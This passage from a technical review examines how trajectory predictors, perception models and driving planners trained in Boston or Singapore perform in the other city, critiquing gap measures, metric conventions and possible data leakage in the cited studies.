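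A developer who wants to know how a finished model's accuracy will change in Singapore should compare its scores in Boston and Singapore. To find out how much accuracy the model loses because it lacked Singapore training data, the developer should compare its Singapore score with that of a second model trained there.

The same-target gap removes differences between the test cities, but it still contains differences between the training sets. If Boston's training data are simply better, for example because there are more of them, the gap shrinks in Singapore and grows in Boston. Averaging the two gaps cancels this effect, as long as it adds the same amount to a model's error in both test cities:

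average gap = [(S→B − B→B) + (B→S − S→S)] / 2

Here S→B is the error of a model trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, and so on. The average is 0.45 metres for SHIFT and 0.61 for the SNGP without rules, which suggests that SHIFT adapts somewhat better overall to a mismatch between the cities. This calculation requires testing in both directions.

A model can have a small gap and still have large errors. The pretrained CoverNet has the smallest gap in Singapore of any model in the table, but SHIFT's error there is more than a metre lower, whichever city it was trained in. The gap should therefore be reported alongside the errors used to calculate it.

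Phan-Minh and colleagues include a baseline that could measure each city's difficulty separately. It takes minutes to run and assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed and heading. Because it learns nothing from data, any difference between its scores in Boston and Singapore would come from the test samples alone.

Schlauch and colleagues also ran home-and-away tests on Argoverse 2, whose six cities are all American. The error of an SNGP without rules, trained in Palo Alto, rose from 4.23 metres there to 4.55 in the other five cities. A version trained in Miami went from 3.88 to 4.15 metres, so both increases were about 7 to 8%. On nuScenes, the same model's error rose by 7% from Boston to Singapore and by 20% from Singapore to Boston. In this comparison, moving a predictor from Boston to Singapore therefore raised its error no more than moving it between cities that drive on the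 same side. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that left-hand traffic may not explain all of the increase in error in Singapore.

### Why models trained in Singapore lose more

Every model in the table has a larger gap in Boston than in Singapore. Manas and colleagues find a related asymmetry, in which SHIFT improves on the rule-informed SNGP by more when moving from Singapore to Boston than in the other direction. They suggest that Singapore's challenging and diverse data help a model generalize.

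The asymmetry the paper tries to explain is tiny. SHIFT's advantage is 0.20 metres from Singapore to Boston and 0.17 metres from Boston to Singapore. The difference of 0.03 metres is well within the variation between training runs, since SHIFT's Singapore-to-Boston score alone has a standard deviation of 0.14 metres.

The absolute errors also suggest that training on Singapore's data does not make a model generalize well. The model trained in Singapore has an error of 4.97 metres in Boston, the highest of SHIFT's four results. The model trained in Boston has an error of 4.48 metres in Singapore, close to the 4.28 metres of the model trained there.

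A simpler explanation is that Singapore has less training data, and the tests with reduced data give a rough estimate of the effect. On the standard split, SHIFT's error is 4.15 metres with all the training data, 4.28 with half of it and 4.60 with a tenth, so each halving adds about 0.13 or 0.14 metres. Singapore has 36% fewer samples than Boston, or about two thirds of a halving, which would add 0.09 metres.

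If both cities had the same amount of data, SHIFT's gap would shrink from 0.70 to about 0.61 metres in Boston and grow from 0.20 to about 0.29 metres in Singapore. The difference between the gaps would fall from 0.50 to 0.32 metres, so by this estimate the size of the training sets explains about a third of the asymmetry. Schlauch and colleagues report errors at more training-set sizes for the SNGP without rules: 4.53 metres with all the data, 4.57 with 50%, 4.68 with 30% and 5.00 with 10%. Going from Boston's share of the data to Singapore's would add about 0.06 metres to that model's error, which explains a little over 40% of its smaller asymmetry.

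Both estimates could be too low. Schlauch and colleagues removed samples at random, and Manas and colleagues probably did the same. Each scene supplies dozens of samples, so a random half still covers nearly all the streets and both cities. Singapore's training set, by contrast, is smaller because it contains fewer scenes. Manas and colleagues also changed the learning rate, from 0.02 with all the data to 0.0005 with half of it, so their runs differ in more than the amount of data.

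A better check would be to train the model on a subset of whole Boston scenes, with as many scenes and samples as Singapore's data. If the gap in Boston stayed much larger than the gap in Singapore, something other than the amount of data would have to explain the difference.

To test the idea about diversity directly, researchers would have to train the two models on equal amounts of data and test both on a third city. With only Boston and Singapore, they can't tell whether a model has high error in the other city because it generalizes poorly or because that city is hard for any model trained elsewhere.

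### Likelihood and rank in the new city

SHIFT's main purpose is to produce better probabilities, and here the cross-city results are mixed.

| Training and test city | NLL, SNGP with all rules | NLL, SHIFT | Rank, SNGP with all rules | Rank, SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Boston | 3.22 | 3.19 | 12.56 | 12.23 |
| Singapore to Boston | 3.60 | 3.54 | 19.34 | 17.55 |
| Singapore to Singapore | 3.29 | 3.23 | 12.95 | 12.46 |
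| Boston to Singapore | 3.46 | 3.47 | 17.95 | 16.62 |

When trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, SHIFT chooses better paths than the rule-informed SNGP, with an error of 4.48 metres instead of 4.65. But it gives the correct candidate about the same probability, so it has no advantage in likelihood. SHIFT's likelihood gap between the two cities is larger than SNGP's, 0.24 compared with 0.17, because SHIFT did better in Boston.

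An NLL of 3.23 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 4.0% for the correct candidate, and 3.47 corresponds to 3.1%. In Boston, SHIFT's mean falls from 4.1% with local training to 2.9% without it. Models trained in the other city still do much better than a uniform guess, which would give each path 0.24%.

SHIFT's minADE₅ in Singapore rises from 2.16 metres with local training to 2.41 without it. That gap of 0.25 metres, or 12%, is larger than the one for the top path. In Boston, the minADE₅ gap is 0.36 metres, or 17%. The correct path also drops four or five places in the ranking on average. The whole group of favoured paths therefore fits the new city less well, since minADE₅ would hardly change if the model's only mistake were to rank the wrong side of the road just above the correct path.

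Neither NLL nor rank shows whether the models were overconfident. Suppose a predictor's first choice is right 17% of the time in Boston and 12% in Singapore. If its confidence also falls to 12%, its likelihood gets worse but its probabilities are still calibrated, and a planner can respond by driving more cautiously. If its confidence stays at 17%, the planner has no sign that the predictions are less reliable. ECE can distinguish these cases, but Manas and colleagues report it only for the standard split, where SHIFT has 0.02, the SNGPs 0.03 and CoverNet 0.05. They also don't compare SHIFT's epistemic uncertainty between the training city and the other city, although the model calculates it for every sample.

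The claim that SHIFT has better-calibrated uncertainty in a new city therefore still needs evidence. Providing it would take little extra work, because both figures can come from the trained models and their existing predictions. ECE should be calculated separately for each city, since overconfidence in one and underconfidence in the other can cancel out in a pooled score.

### What an average distance hides

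Average error can give a much better score to a prediction that implies a head-on crash than to one that only gets the speed wrong. Suppose a car turns at a junction, and a model predicts the first four seconds perfectly but puts the car in the oncoming lane, 3.5 metres to the side, for the last two. Four of the 12 points are off by 3.5 metres, so the average error is 1.17 metres. If a car instead drives straight on at 10 metres per second and the model predicts the right lane but a speed of 8, the error grows by a metre every half second and averages 6.5 metres.

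SHIFT's whole gap of 0.20 metres in Singapore could come from an extra 17% of its predictions ending in the wrong lane like this. It could equally come from predicted speeds being off by another 0.06 metres per second on average, with no extra predictions ending in the wrong lane, and minADE cannot distinguish the two.

minADE₁ depends so much on speed that a model can do well without any information about the road. The baseline that assumes constant speed and heading scores 4.61 metres on the standard split, better than CoverNet's 4.92.

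The off-road rate is a partial remedy. *Context-Aware Scene Prediction Network (CASPNet)* (2022) defines it as the share of predicted paths that do not lie entirely within the drivable area. Schlauch and colleagues report the reverse, the share that complies. For the SNGP without rules:

| Test city | Trained in that city | Trained in the other city |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Singapore | 85.3% | 83.3% |

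In Boston, the model trained in Singapore complies less often than the model trained locally, 90.4% compared with 93.3%. It still complies more often there than in Singapore, where it scores 85.3%, because staying on the road is easier in Boston. Comparing only its own two scores would therefore make the move to an unfamiliar city look like an improvement.

A model can keep most of its predictions on the road and still be inaccurate. When transferred from Singapore to Boston, the CoverNet pretrained on the drivable-area rule stays on the road in 96.1% of its predictions, the best result of the four models that Schlauch and colleagues tested. It also has the worst distance error, 6.65 metres. They suspect that the pretraining biases the model too strongly towards drivable paths.

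A good off-road rate on a benchmark may not hold on other roads either. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of the roads in realistic ways and made predictors that never left the road on the benchmark go off-road in more than 60% of the scenes. Their program searched for changes that would cause failures, so this is not an estimate of the off-road rate in an ordinary new city, but it shows how much a model can depend on the road shapes in its training data.

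The off-road rate's biggest weakness in a test between left-hand and right-hand traffic is that the drivable area includes the oncoming lane, so a path straight into opposing traffic counts as fully compliant.

Researchers can count wrong-way paths using the lane directions in the nuScenes map. A program looks up the lane under each predicted point and compares its direction with the path's. A prediction counts as wrong-way if it runs against the lane for, say, at least a second. Inside a junction, where lanes cross, only the lane at the end of the turn should count. CoverNet and SHIFT give a probability for every candidate path, so the program can also add up the probabilities of the wrong-way ones. This would show a tendency towards the wrong side even when the most probable path is correct.

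The same count should first be run on the true paths, because human drivers cross into the oncoming lane to pass parked cars and because maps contain errors. For example, *TerraZero* (2026), a study of driving policies trained in simulation, found that the off-road measure flagged recorded human drivers several times as often on its converted maps of Boston and Pittsburgh as elsewhere.

CoverNet's candidate paths can be up to 4 metres from the real ones they stand for, which is more than the width of a lane. The closest candidate to the path of a car in the correct lane might therefore lie in the oncoming lane, and a right turn in Boston and a right turn in Singapore might even share a correct answer. A list with a covering distance of 2 metres would separate the lanes better, but it needs 2,206 paths. Phan-Minh and colleagues tried such a list on the standard split and found a higher minADE₁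 than with 415 paths (5.41 metres compared with 5.07), possibly because nuScenes is too small to learn so many options.

### Newer predictors

SHIFT is no longer close to the best accuracy on nuScenes. *BEVTraj* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three other predictors, MTR, Wayformer and DeMo, on the standard validation samples. Their minADE₅ was between 1.27 and 1.42 metres, depending on the model and how much of the map it received, compared with 2.13 for SHIFT. The final error of their top path was between 6.9 and 8.0 metres, compared with 9.2 for SHIFT. The comparison is not exact, because these models received two seconds of past movement and SHIFT received one, but the difference is large.

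None of these results uses a city split. The latest studies to train in Boston and test in Singapore evaluate planners. Fang and colleagues used SparseDrive, and *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) tests a vision-language-model planner that first adapts to unlabelled Singapore data. For trajectory predictors that work without such data, the SHIFT results seem to be the most recent four-way test.

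Newer predictors may not have similar gaps, because many of them receive the map as connected lines instead of a drawing. Kong and colleagues point out that a drawing can blur the direction of lanes and the connections between them. A model that receives this information in a clear form has a better chance of learning to follow the lane instead of keeping to one side. Kong and colleagues' own model could have a larger gap. It replaces the map with features from cameras and lidar, so in a new city it would also have to handle unfamiliar markings and buildings.

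*TerraZero* shows that a driving model can switch to driving on the other side of the road with almost no loss of realism. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. The study attributes this to rewards for progress along the road and to random variation in how the simulated vehicles handle. These policies learn by trial and error to control their own movements, whereas a trajectory predictor learns from recordings to predict what others will do. The result therefore doesn't show that a predictor would transfer as well, but it weakens the argument that a drop in performance between Boston and Singapore is unavoidable.

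A four-way test of a newer model would need ten training runs, five in each city. Pretraining needs care because newer predictors often train on several datasets, and nuPlan, one of the largest, also contains Boston and Singapore. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests a predictor across datasets, uses only the Pittsburgh part of nuPlan for training because the other parts share city maps with nuScenes. A predictor pretrained on all of nuPlan would already have trained on Singapore's traffic, so Singapore could not serve as a new city in the test.

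## Running the test on perception models and planners

Detectors, segmentation models and most planners take camera images or lidar scans as input, unlike trajectory predictors, so differences in light, buildings and road markings can affect their scores too. Few published tests of these models include a version trained only in the test city, so the same-target gap is hard to calculate.

### From Singapore to Boston on three tasks

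CityTransfer-Bench, a benchmark introduced with *CityGen*, trains models on Singapore scenes and tests them on Boston ones. It uses three existing camera models: StreamPETR detects objects, Cross-View Transformer assigns classes to the ground as seen from above, and UniAD plans the car's path. Each model also has a reference version trained on both cities.

| Training data | Detection mAP | Detection score (NDS) | Segmentation IoU | Planning L2 error | Collision rate |
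|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 16.45% | 34.82% | 76.0% | 0.871 m | 0.373% |
| Singapore only | 10.18% | 28.05% | 43.5% | 1.045 m | 0.442% |
| Singapore, plus images from CityGen | 13.06% | 33.95% | 50.8% | 0.984 m | 0.350% |
| Share of the gap CityGen closes | 46% | 87% | 23% | 35% | 133% |

Without Boston data, detection mAP is 38% lower and segmentation 43% lower, while L2 error is only 20% higher. The reference model trained on both cities instead of Boston alone, so these differences are not same-target gaps. It had 28,130 training keyframes, compared with 12,435 for the Singapore model, so part of its advantage may come from more data.

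The reference model may also have trained on its own test scenes. *CityGen* describes its training data as the full nuScenes dataset and its test data as all Boston scenes. If that is literally true, 15,695 of the 18,785 labelled Boston keyframes, or 84%, would be in both sets. The test may cover only the 3,090 Boston keyframes in the official validation part, but the model would still have trained on most of those streets. MapTRv2's mapping score fell by over half on new streets in the same two cities. Segmenting the ground from camera images is a similar task, so unfamiliar streets alone could explain a 43% drop.

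A better reference would train on 12,435 Boston keyframes from streets outside the test area.

The detection scores are also lower than expected. StreamPETR's developers reported 45.0% mAP for a light version of the model on the standard validation scenes, nearly three times the 16.45% of the two-city model here. Boston is unlikely to be the reason, since the three detectors that Caesar and colleagues tested did slightly worse on Singapore scenes than on the whole validation set. Unfamiliar streets are not the reason either, since SparseDrive reached 32.8% even on the same-city disjoint split. Testing on training scenes would normally raise the score, so the low figure is some evidence that the test set is smaller than described.

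*CityGen* doesn't explain the low score. The images may have been too small, the training too short, or the boxes wrongly converted. Running StreamPETR's public weights through the same Boston test would help narrow down the cause. A score near 45% would suggest a problem with the training, while a score near 16% would suggest a problem with the test itself. Until that is done, the 38% drop is weak evidence about how a properly working detector would perform in Boston.

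### What CityGen adds from Boston

Each model trains first on the Singapore scenes that CityGen redrew using descriptions of unlabelled Boston video, then on the real Singapore scenes. If that video came from nuScenes and the test covers all Boston scenes, the descriptions come from the test scenes. The image generator also has to learn how boxes and map lines correspond to pictures, and *CityGen* does not specify which city's labelled scenes the generator learned this from.

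The redrawn scenes keep the original road layout and vehicle positions so that the Singapore labels still fit. As a result, cars drive on the left in streets that look like Boston. These images can help a detector recognise Boston's buildings and light, but they give a planner no examples of driving on the right and could teach it to keep left in Boston.

The planning results are mixed. Without any generated images, UniAD's L2 error in Boston was 1.045 metres. It rose to 1.169 metres when the generator used descriptions of Singapore, and fell to 0.984 metres when it used descriptions of Boston. Another image generator, Panacea, had a marginally lower L2 error, 0.982 metres, but the highest collision rate of the methods compared, 0.555%.

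Collision rates this low do not reliably show which method is safer. With half of the real Singapore training data, CityGen's collision rate fell from 0.350% to 0.333%, although its L2 error rose to 1.116 metres. Its apparent advantage over the two-city model (0.350% compared with 0.373%) is about the same size as that drop.

CityGen raises the detection score by 5.9 points. Higher mAP accounts for 1.4 of these, and the other 4.5 come from more accurate boxes around the objects that the detector finds. The detector still misses many objects that the two-city model finds.

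### Adapting lidar and camera models to Singapore

Segmentation studies that adapt from Boston to Singapore provide a cleaner comparison, because they include a model trained on Singapore labels alone. *LiOn-XA* collects results for several methods that train on labelled Boston scans and unlabelled Singapore scans, then assign a class to every Singapore lidar point.

The scores below are the mean IoU over all classes. The first test takes its labels from the nuScenes object boxes and has four object classes and a background class. The second takes its labels from nuScenes-Lidarseg, in which annotators labelled individual points, and has six classes, such as vehicle, sidewalk and vegetation.

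| Method | Classes from object boxes | nuScenes-Lidarseg |
|---|---|---|
| Boston labels only, no adaptation | 61.3% | 68.2% |
| xMUDA | 62.7% | 69.4% |
| AUDA | 63.1% | – |
| DsCML + CMAL | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| CM-CL + PL | 66.7% | – |
| LiOn-XA | 68.9% | 72.8% |
| Singapore labels only | 71.6% | 79.6% |

The same-target gap is 10.3 points in the first test and 11.4 in the second. The model with Singapore labels did better even though it had 9,665 training keyframes, compared with 15,695 from Boston. As in the trajectory tests, though, its training and test scenes probably share streets, which may inflate the gap.

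The first four methods combine a network that processes camera images with one that processes lidar points. In xMUDA, each network also learns to predict the other's output. This requires no labels, so the networks can train on unlabelled Singapore recordings. If glare degrades the camera network's predictions, for example, the lidar network's output can still guide its training. The camera networks in xMUDA and DsCML + CMAL alone score 59.3% and 63.4% in the first test, compared with 53.4% without adaptation and 66.4% with Singapore labels.

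LiOn-XA does the same without a camera. One of its networks reads the lidar points in 3D, and the other reads them as a flat image of distances. LiOn-XA also adds discriminators, which are networks trained to identify the city a scan came from using the segmentation networks' outputs. The segmentation networks are trained to make the discriminators misidentify the city, which pushes them towards features that the two cities share. Removing the discriminators lowers the score in the first test from 68.9% to 66.4%.

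By these figures, LiOn-XA closes 74% of the gap in the first test and 40% in the second, but both percentages need to be interpreted with caution. The rows for Boston labels and Singapore labels seem to come from the earlier camera-and-lidar networks, which covered only the front camera's view, while LiOn-XA uses scans from all directions. The paper also lists the same three Singapore-label scores for another experiment with a different test set, so one entry is probably a copying error. LiOn-XA's final version, like xMUDA's, was chosen using labelled Singapore validation scans.

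The driving side probably has little to do with the gap, because cars and pavements get the same labels whichever side traffic drives on. LiOn-XA also mirrors scans at random during training, so its networks are trained on some Boston scans in which traffic keeps left.

Most camera studies have no such help from lidar in the new city. *DualCross* covers this case by using lidar only while training in Boston, where it helps the model learn to judge distance. In Singapore, the model uses only its cameras.

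### How planner scores can hide an unfamiliar city

AD-MLP is the best-known planner that does well on nuScenes without any information about the road. It is a small network that receives only ego status and the car's recent path. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares it with planners that have cameras. All of these planners were trained on both cities, and the comparison includes 689 validation samples in which the car has to turn.

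| Planner | Input | L2, all | L2, turns | Collisions, all | Collisions, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | Own motion | 0.66 m | 1.13 m | 0.28% | 1.40% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 0.95 m | 1.59 m | 0.45% | 0.47% |
| VAD-Tiny | Cameras | 0.91 m | 1.27 m | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| SparseDrive-S | Cameras and own motion | 0.65 m | 0.85 m | 0.14% | 0.31% |
| PARA-Drive+ | Cameras and own motion | 0.59 m | 0.70 m | 0.19% | 0.24% |

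AD-MLP does almost as well as SparseDrive-S overall because most driving is simple. Only about 11% of the 6,019 validation samples are turns. In most of the others, in both Boston and Singapore, continuing at roughly the current speed is a good plan for the next 3 seconds.

Turns make up only about 11% of the samples, so the average L2 error barely reflects any increase in error on turns when the city changes. If a planner trained in Boston made an extra metre of error on every turn in Singapore, its L2 error over all samples would rise by only 0.11 metres.

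Scoring turns separately therefore makes sense, but L2 error alone is still not enough. On turns, AD-MLP has a lower L2 error than UniAD or VAD-Tiny, neither of which receives the car's own motion, but its collision rate rises fivefold to 1.40%. A cross-city test should report both L2 error and collision rate for turns. It could also include AD-MLP, trained once in each city, as a control. Any gap in its results between cities must come from how people drive there, since the model receives no information about the streets.

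The conference slides for *RoCA* (2026) give another reason to distrust L2 error. A planner called ORION, trained in the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive and given RoCA's extra training, had an error of 0.68 metres on nuScenes without training on any nuScenes data. That is close to the 0.65 metres of SparseDrive-S, which had trained on real recordings from both cities. Moving from computer graphics to real streets is surely a large change for a camera, so ORION's low error may be due more to the car's own motion than to what the planner recognises.

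Camera images do affect planners to some extent. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) kept the planner the same and changed only how its image network was pretrained. Networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs lost a lot of performance in a new city, especially when traffic there drove on the other side of the road. Self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels (for example by filling in hidden parts), lost less in both nuScenes and NAVSIM. A planner that ignored its cameras would show no such difference. The amount of pretraining data may explain part of the difference, though, because public self-supervised networks such as DINOv2 learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains.

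### RoCA on all scenes and on turns

RoCA (Robust Cross-domain end-to-end Autonomous driving) is a method for making an existing planner less sensitive to a change of city. It stores 7,168 learned descriptions of driving situations, each paired with a path that a human driver or another vehicle took. For a new scene, a Gaussian process compares the planner's internal description with the stored ones and combines their paths, giving more weight to similar situations. It also estimates how uncertain the result is. The original planner then trains further with this module as a teacher.

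The Gaussian process can produce a path without labels, so it can also be used to train the planner on unlabelled recordings from the new city.

Yasarla and colleagues trained two planners, VAD-Tiny and SparseDrive-S, in each city and tested them in the other. The table shows their results for training in Boston and testing in Singapore.

| Planner and training | Singapore data used | L2, all | L2, turns | Collisions, all | Collisions, turns |
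|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-Tiny | None | 1.245 m | 1.629 m | 0.430% | 0.482% |
| VAD-Tiny with RoCA | None | 1.178 m | 1.241 m | 0.211% | 0.256% |
| VAD-Tiny with RoCA | Unlabelled | 1.025 m | 1.035 m | 0.192% | 0.231% |
| VAD-Tiny, fine-tuned | Labelled | 1.193 m | 1.402 m | 0.263% | 0.270% |
| VAD-Tiny with RoCA, fine-tuned | Labelled | 0.946 m | 0.897 m | 0.178% | 0.200% |
| SparseDrive-S | None | 0.904 m | 1.061 m | 0.174% | 0.281% |
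| SparseDrive-S with RoCA | None | 0.791 m | 0.942 m | 0.154% | 0.192% |
| SparseDrive-S with RoCA | Unlabelled | 0.711 m | 0.800 m | 0.132% | 0.104% |
| SparseDrive-S, fine-tuned | Labelled | 0.544 m | 0.785 m | 0.114% | 0.199% |
| SparseDrive-S with RoCA, fine-tuned | Labelled | 0.492 m | 0.701 m | 0.096% | 0.094% |

Without any Singapore data, RoCA lowers the L2 error of SparseDrive-S by 0.11 metres on all scenes and by 0.12 on turns. Longer training may explain part of this, since the plain planner trains for 48 epochs and RoCA adds another 20 with the teacher. Yasarla and colleagues don't report results for the plain planner with the same 20 extra epochs. They also don't specify whether the stored paths came only from Boston, so RoCA may have the same leak as CoverNet's list of candidate paths.

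For VAD-Tiny, RoCA without labels beats ordinary fine-tuning with labels. But the fine-tuning seems to have worked poorly, since it lowered the L2 error by only 0.05 metres, to 1.193, while the same model trained on both cities had an error of 0.91 metres on the standard validation set. For SparseDrive-S, fine-tuning lowered the error by 0.36 metres, more than RoCA without labels did. On turns, the two had nearly equal L2 errors, at 0.785 and 0.800 metres. This contradicts the appendix's claim that adaptation without labels beats labelled fine-tuning on turns, at least for this planner's L2 error.

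If the 689 turns are distributed like the rest of the validation data, about 335 are in Singapore, and one plan that collides at every scored moment would add 0.3 percentage points to the collision rate there. The difference between 0.199% and 0.104% is smaller than that, so it is not good evidence that RoCA makes turns safer.

The results give no sign that errors grow more on turns than in other driving, which is a little surprising, since the change of driving side could be expected to affect turns most. Compared with the version trained on both cities, the Boston version of SparseDrive-S has an error 0.25 metres higher on all scenes and 0.21 metres higher on turns. For VAD-Tiny, the increases are 0.34 and 0.36 metres. The comparison is rough because the two-city scores include Boston test samples.

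One reason may be the short horizon. A 3-second plan often begins when the car is already in the turn, so much of the path can be predicted from its position and speed. A sample that starts just before the junction would be a harder test of whether the planner can choose the correct lane.

In the other direction, from Singapore to Boston, turns cannot be compared with all scenes because the paper's two tables contain the same 20 numbers, to the third decimal, for different sets of test samples. One table must be a copying error, since turns in Singapore had a higher L2 error than all scenes in nine of the ten tests. For SparseDrive-S, both tables list an L2 error of 1.014 metres without Boston data, 0.886 with RoCA, 0.688 after unlabelled adaptation, and 0.671 after ordinary fine-tuning.

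Yasarla and colleagues also tested how much labelled data a planner needs in the new city. With a random 15% of Singapore's training samples, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error of SparseDrive-S only from 0.904 to 0.823 metres. Choosing the samples on which the Gaussian process was most uncertain reduced it to 0.793. Using both RoCA's selection and its training reduced it to 0.561 metres, close to what ordinary fine-tuning achieved with all the data.

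### A Boston planner in three Singapore districts

Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on Boston scenes and tested it separately in each Singapore district. Their method adjusts a planner after every frame.

| Test location | L2 error before | L2 error with adaptation | Collision rate before | Collision rate with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
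| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The L2 error in Singapore is 74% to 116% higher than in Boston. Adaptation, which uses the human driver's recorded positions, removes 10% to 36% of that difference.

These scores are for a planner trained in Boston and tested in both cities. Fang and colleagues didn't train a planner in Singapore, so some of the increase may come from districts that are harder for any planner. Holland Village, for example, has many night scenes. The Boston score may also benefit from familiar streets, and the paper doesn't specify which Boston scenes it covers. If they are the 3,090 validation keyframes, a collision rate of 0.01% means that one plan collided at one of the three moments averaged in the score.

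L2 error and collision rate are only loosely related across the districts. One-North and Queenstown have almost the same L2 error, but One-North's collision rate is more than four times Queenstown's.

Fang and colleagues also picked out the Singapore scenes with the most interaction between road users, less than 5% of the test data. In these scenes, the Boston planner's L2 error was 0.84 metres, lower than in any whole district, but its collision rate was 1.15%. A plan in dense traffic can be close to the human's path and still hit something because there is little room. Adaptation reduced the collision rate to 0.29%, though this is weak evidence because there are so few scenes. Adding artificial fog to the images, without any adaptation, reduced the rate from 1.15% to 0.51%.

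### Why the SparseDrive figures disagree

Yasarla et al. and Fang et al. both trained SparseDrive on the Boston data and tested it on the Singapore data, but the L2 errors they report differ by 0.15 to 0.4 metres.

| Study | Trained in | Tested in | How the L2 error is averaged | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasarla and colleagues | Both cities | Both cities | Standardised | 0.65 m | 0.14% |
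| Yasarla and colleagues | Boston | Singapore | Standardised | 0.904 m | 0.174% |
| Yasarla and colleagues | Boston | Singapore | As in VAD | 0.70 m | 0.15% |
| Fang and colleagues | Both cities | Both cities | End points only | 1.13 m | 0.30% |
| Fang and colleagues | Boston | Boston | Not specified | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Fang and colleagues | Boston | Singapore districts | Not specified | 1.06–1.32 m | 0.10–0.51% |

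How a planner's errors are averaged can change its score more than the city does. Suppose a plan is off by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.1 metres at half-second intervals over three seconds. An end-point score averages the errors at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, which are 0.3, 1.0 and 2.1, to give 1.13 metres. VAD first averages all the errors up to each of those moments, which gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.93, and then averages these three values, so the same plan scores 0.54 metres.

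The standardised version that Yasarla and colleagues prefer also specifies how to treat invalid frames and how finely to divide the ground when checking for collisions. Their Boston planner's error in Singapore is 0.904 metres under this version and 0.70 metres under VAD's.

The choice of version can reverse which direction of transfer looks harder. With the standardised version, VAD-Tiny does worse going from Boston to Singapore (1.245 metres) than from Singapore to Boston (1.157). With VAD's own version, Singapore to Boston is worse, at 0.86 metres compared with 0.78.

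Fang and colleagues don't specify which version they used for their district results. The Boston score of 0.61 metres suggests VAD's, because Poh and colleagues found the same error with that version for the two-city model on the standard split, while the end-point score was 1.13. If so, the 1.06 to 1.32 metres should be compared with 0.70, and the two studies disagree even more. If the district scores were end-point scores and only the Boston score used VAD's version, most of the apparent loss could disappear. Nothing in the paper indicates such a mix-up, but anyone who repeats the experiment should score all four locations with the same script.

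Yasarla and colleagues test on all of Singapore's validation samples together, while Fang and colleagues report each district separately. This difference alone could not explain the gap between their results, because no weighted average of Fang and colleagues' district figures (1.06, 1.08 and 1.32) could be as low as Yasarla and colleagues' 0.904. Fang and colleagues may have used Singapore scenes from outside the official validation set, which would be legitimate for a planner trained only in Boston.

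SparseDrive normally trains in two stages, first on perception and then on all tasks together. Fang and colleagues used 100 epochs for the first stage and 10 for the second, while Yasarla and colleagues trained their base planners for 48 epochs. More than twice as many passes through a single city's data could have overfit Fang and colleagues' model to Boston's streets, which would be consistent with its very good Boston score and large drops in performance elsewhere. Testing checkpoints from throughout training would show whether the Singapore error rises while the Boston error falls.

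**Model size.** The two models have 86.1 and 88.5 million parameters, so size is an unlikely explanation.

In all the studies, a Boston-trained SparseDrive does worse in Singapore than a planner with Singapore data, but the size of the gap varies. An L2 error published in one study should not serve as the baseline for a new method tested with a different evaluation script.

### What happens when the pedestrian disappears

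In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether planners respond to what their cameras record. They took 88 nuScenes frames from Boston and 148 from Singapore, each showing a pedestrian close to the car's route. They then erased the pedestrian from the image and ran the planner again to get a new plan. They tested six published models, three of them planners such as DiffusionDrive and three built on vision-language models.

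Erasing the pedestrian changed the six models' L2 errors by at most 0.07 metres, and for three of them the error fell slightly. A planner could therefore fail to detect pedestrians in a new city without this showing in its L2 error.

The plans hardly changed even when the car would otherwise have passed close to a pedestrian. Yang and colleagues also took 246 further Singapore scenes from NAVSIM and varied the car's speed to create cases where the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within a metre of that person. The visible pedestrian made the model keep a clearly larger distance in only 15 of 787 such cases (1.9%). For all six models, darkening the image to look like night changed the plans more than removing the pedestrian did.

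Yang and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis made on Boston frames also holds for the same models in Singapore. This does not test training in one city and driving in another, because DiffusionDrive and the two other planners had trained on NAVSIM data, which includes both cities. Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions from the Boston results before calculating the Singapore ones, and four came true. The models' ranking by how far they plan to drive was similar in both cities, with a correlation of 0.90. For the ranking by how steady the plans are when no reaction is necessary, the correlation was 0.60, exactly the threshold they had set. This second result is weak, because five models in random order would reach 0.60 about one time in six.

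The exact values carried over less well. Only 60% of them stayed within the uncertainty range estimated in Boston.

The planned distance is the most useful of these measurements for a cross-city test. DiffusionDrive planned to travel half as far as the human driver and rarely reached the pedestrian. SimLingo, a model trained in simulation, planned more than twice the human distance and collided most often. When the car's speed was set to 8 metres per second, erasing the pedestrian changed no model's collision rate by more than 4 percentage points, so the low collision rates mostly reflect short plans.

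A planner that becomes hesitant in an unfamiliar city could have fewer collisions there for the same reason. Dividing the length of each plan by the distance the human drove would reveal this hesitation, and needs only the paths that an L2 test already compares. In a simulator, a hesitant planner can also fail by running out of time, which an open-loop test doesn't measure. Many of the failures that Wang and colleagues recorded after the change of city were of this kind.

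## Finding out what caused a drop

Moving a model from Boston to Singapore changes the side of the road cars drive on, the streets, the mix of manoeuvres and the recording car, and brings more night scenes. Any of these differences could lower the model's score. To find the cause, a researcher has to hold one difference constant and see how much of the drop remains, or change only that difference and see how large a drop it causes.

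If a model trained on Boston data scores lower in Singapore, the best first control is to train a second model on Singapore data and test both on the same Singapore test set. The gap between their scores then can't come from Singapore being a harder test city, but it still reflects every difference between the two training sets.

### Training data

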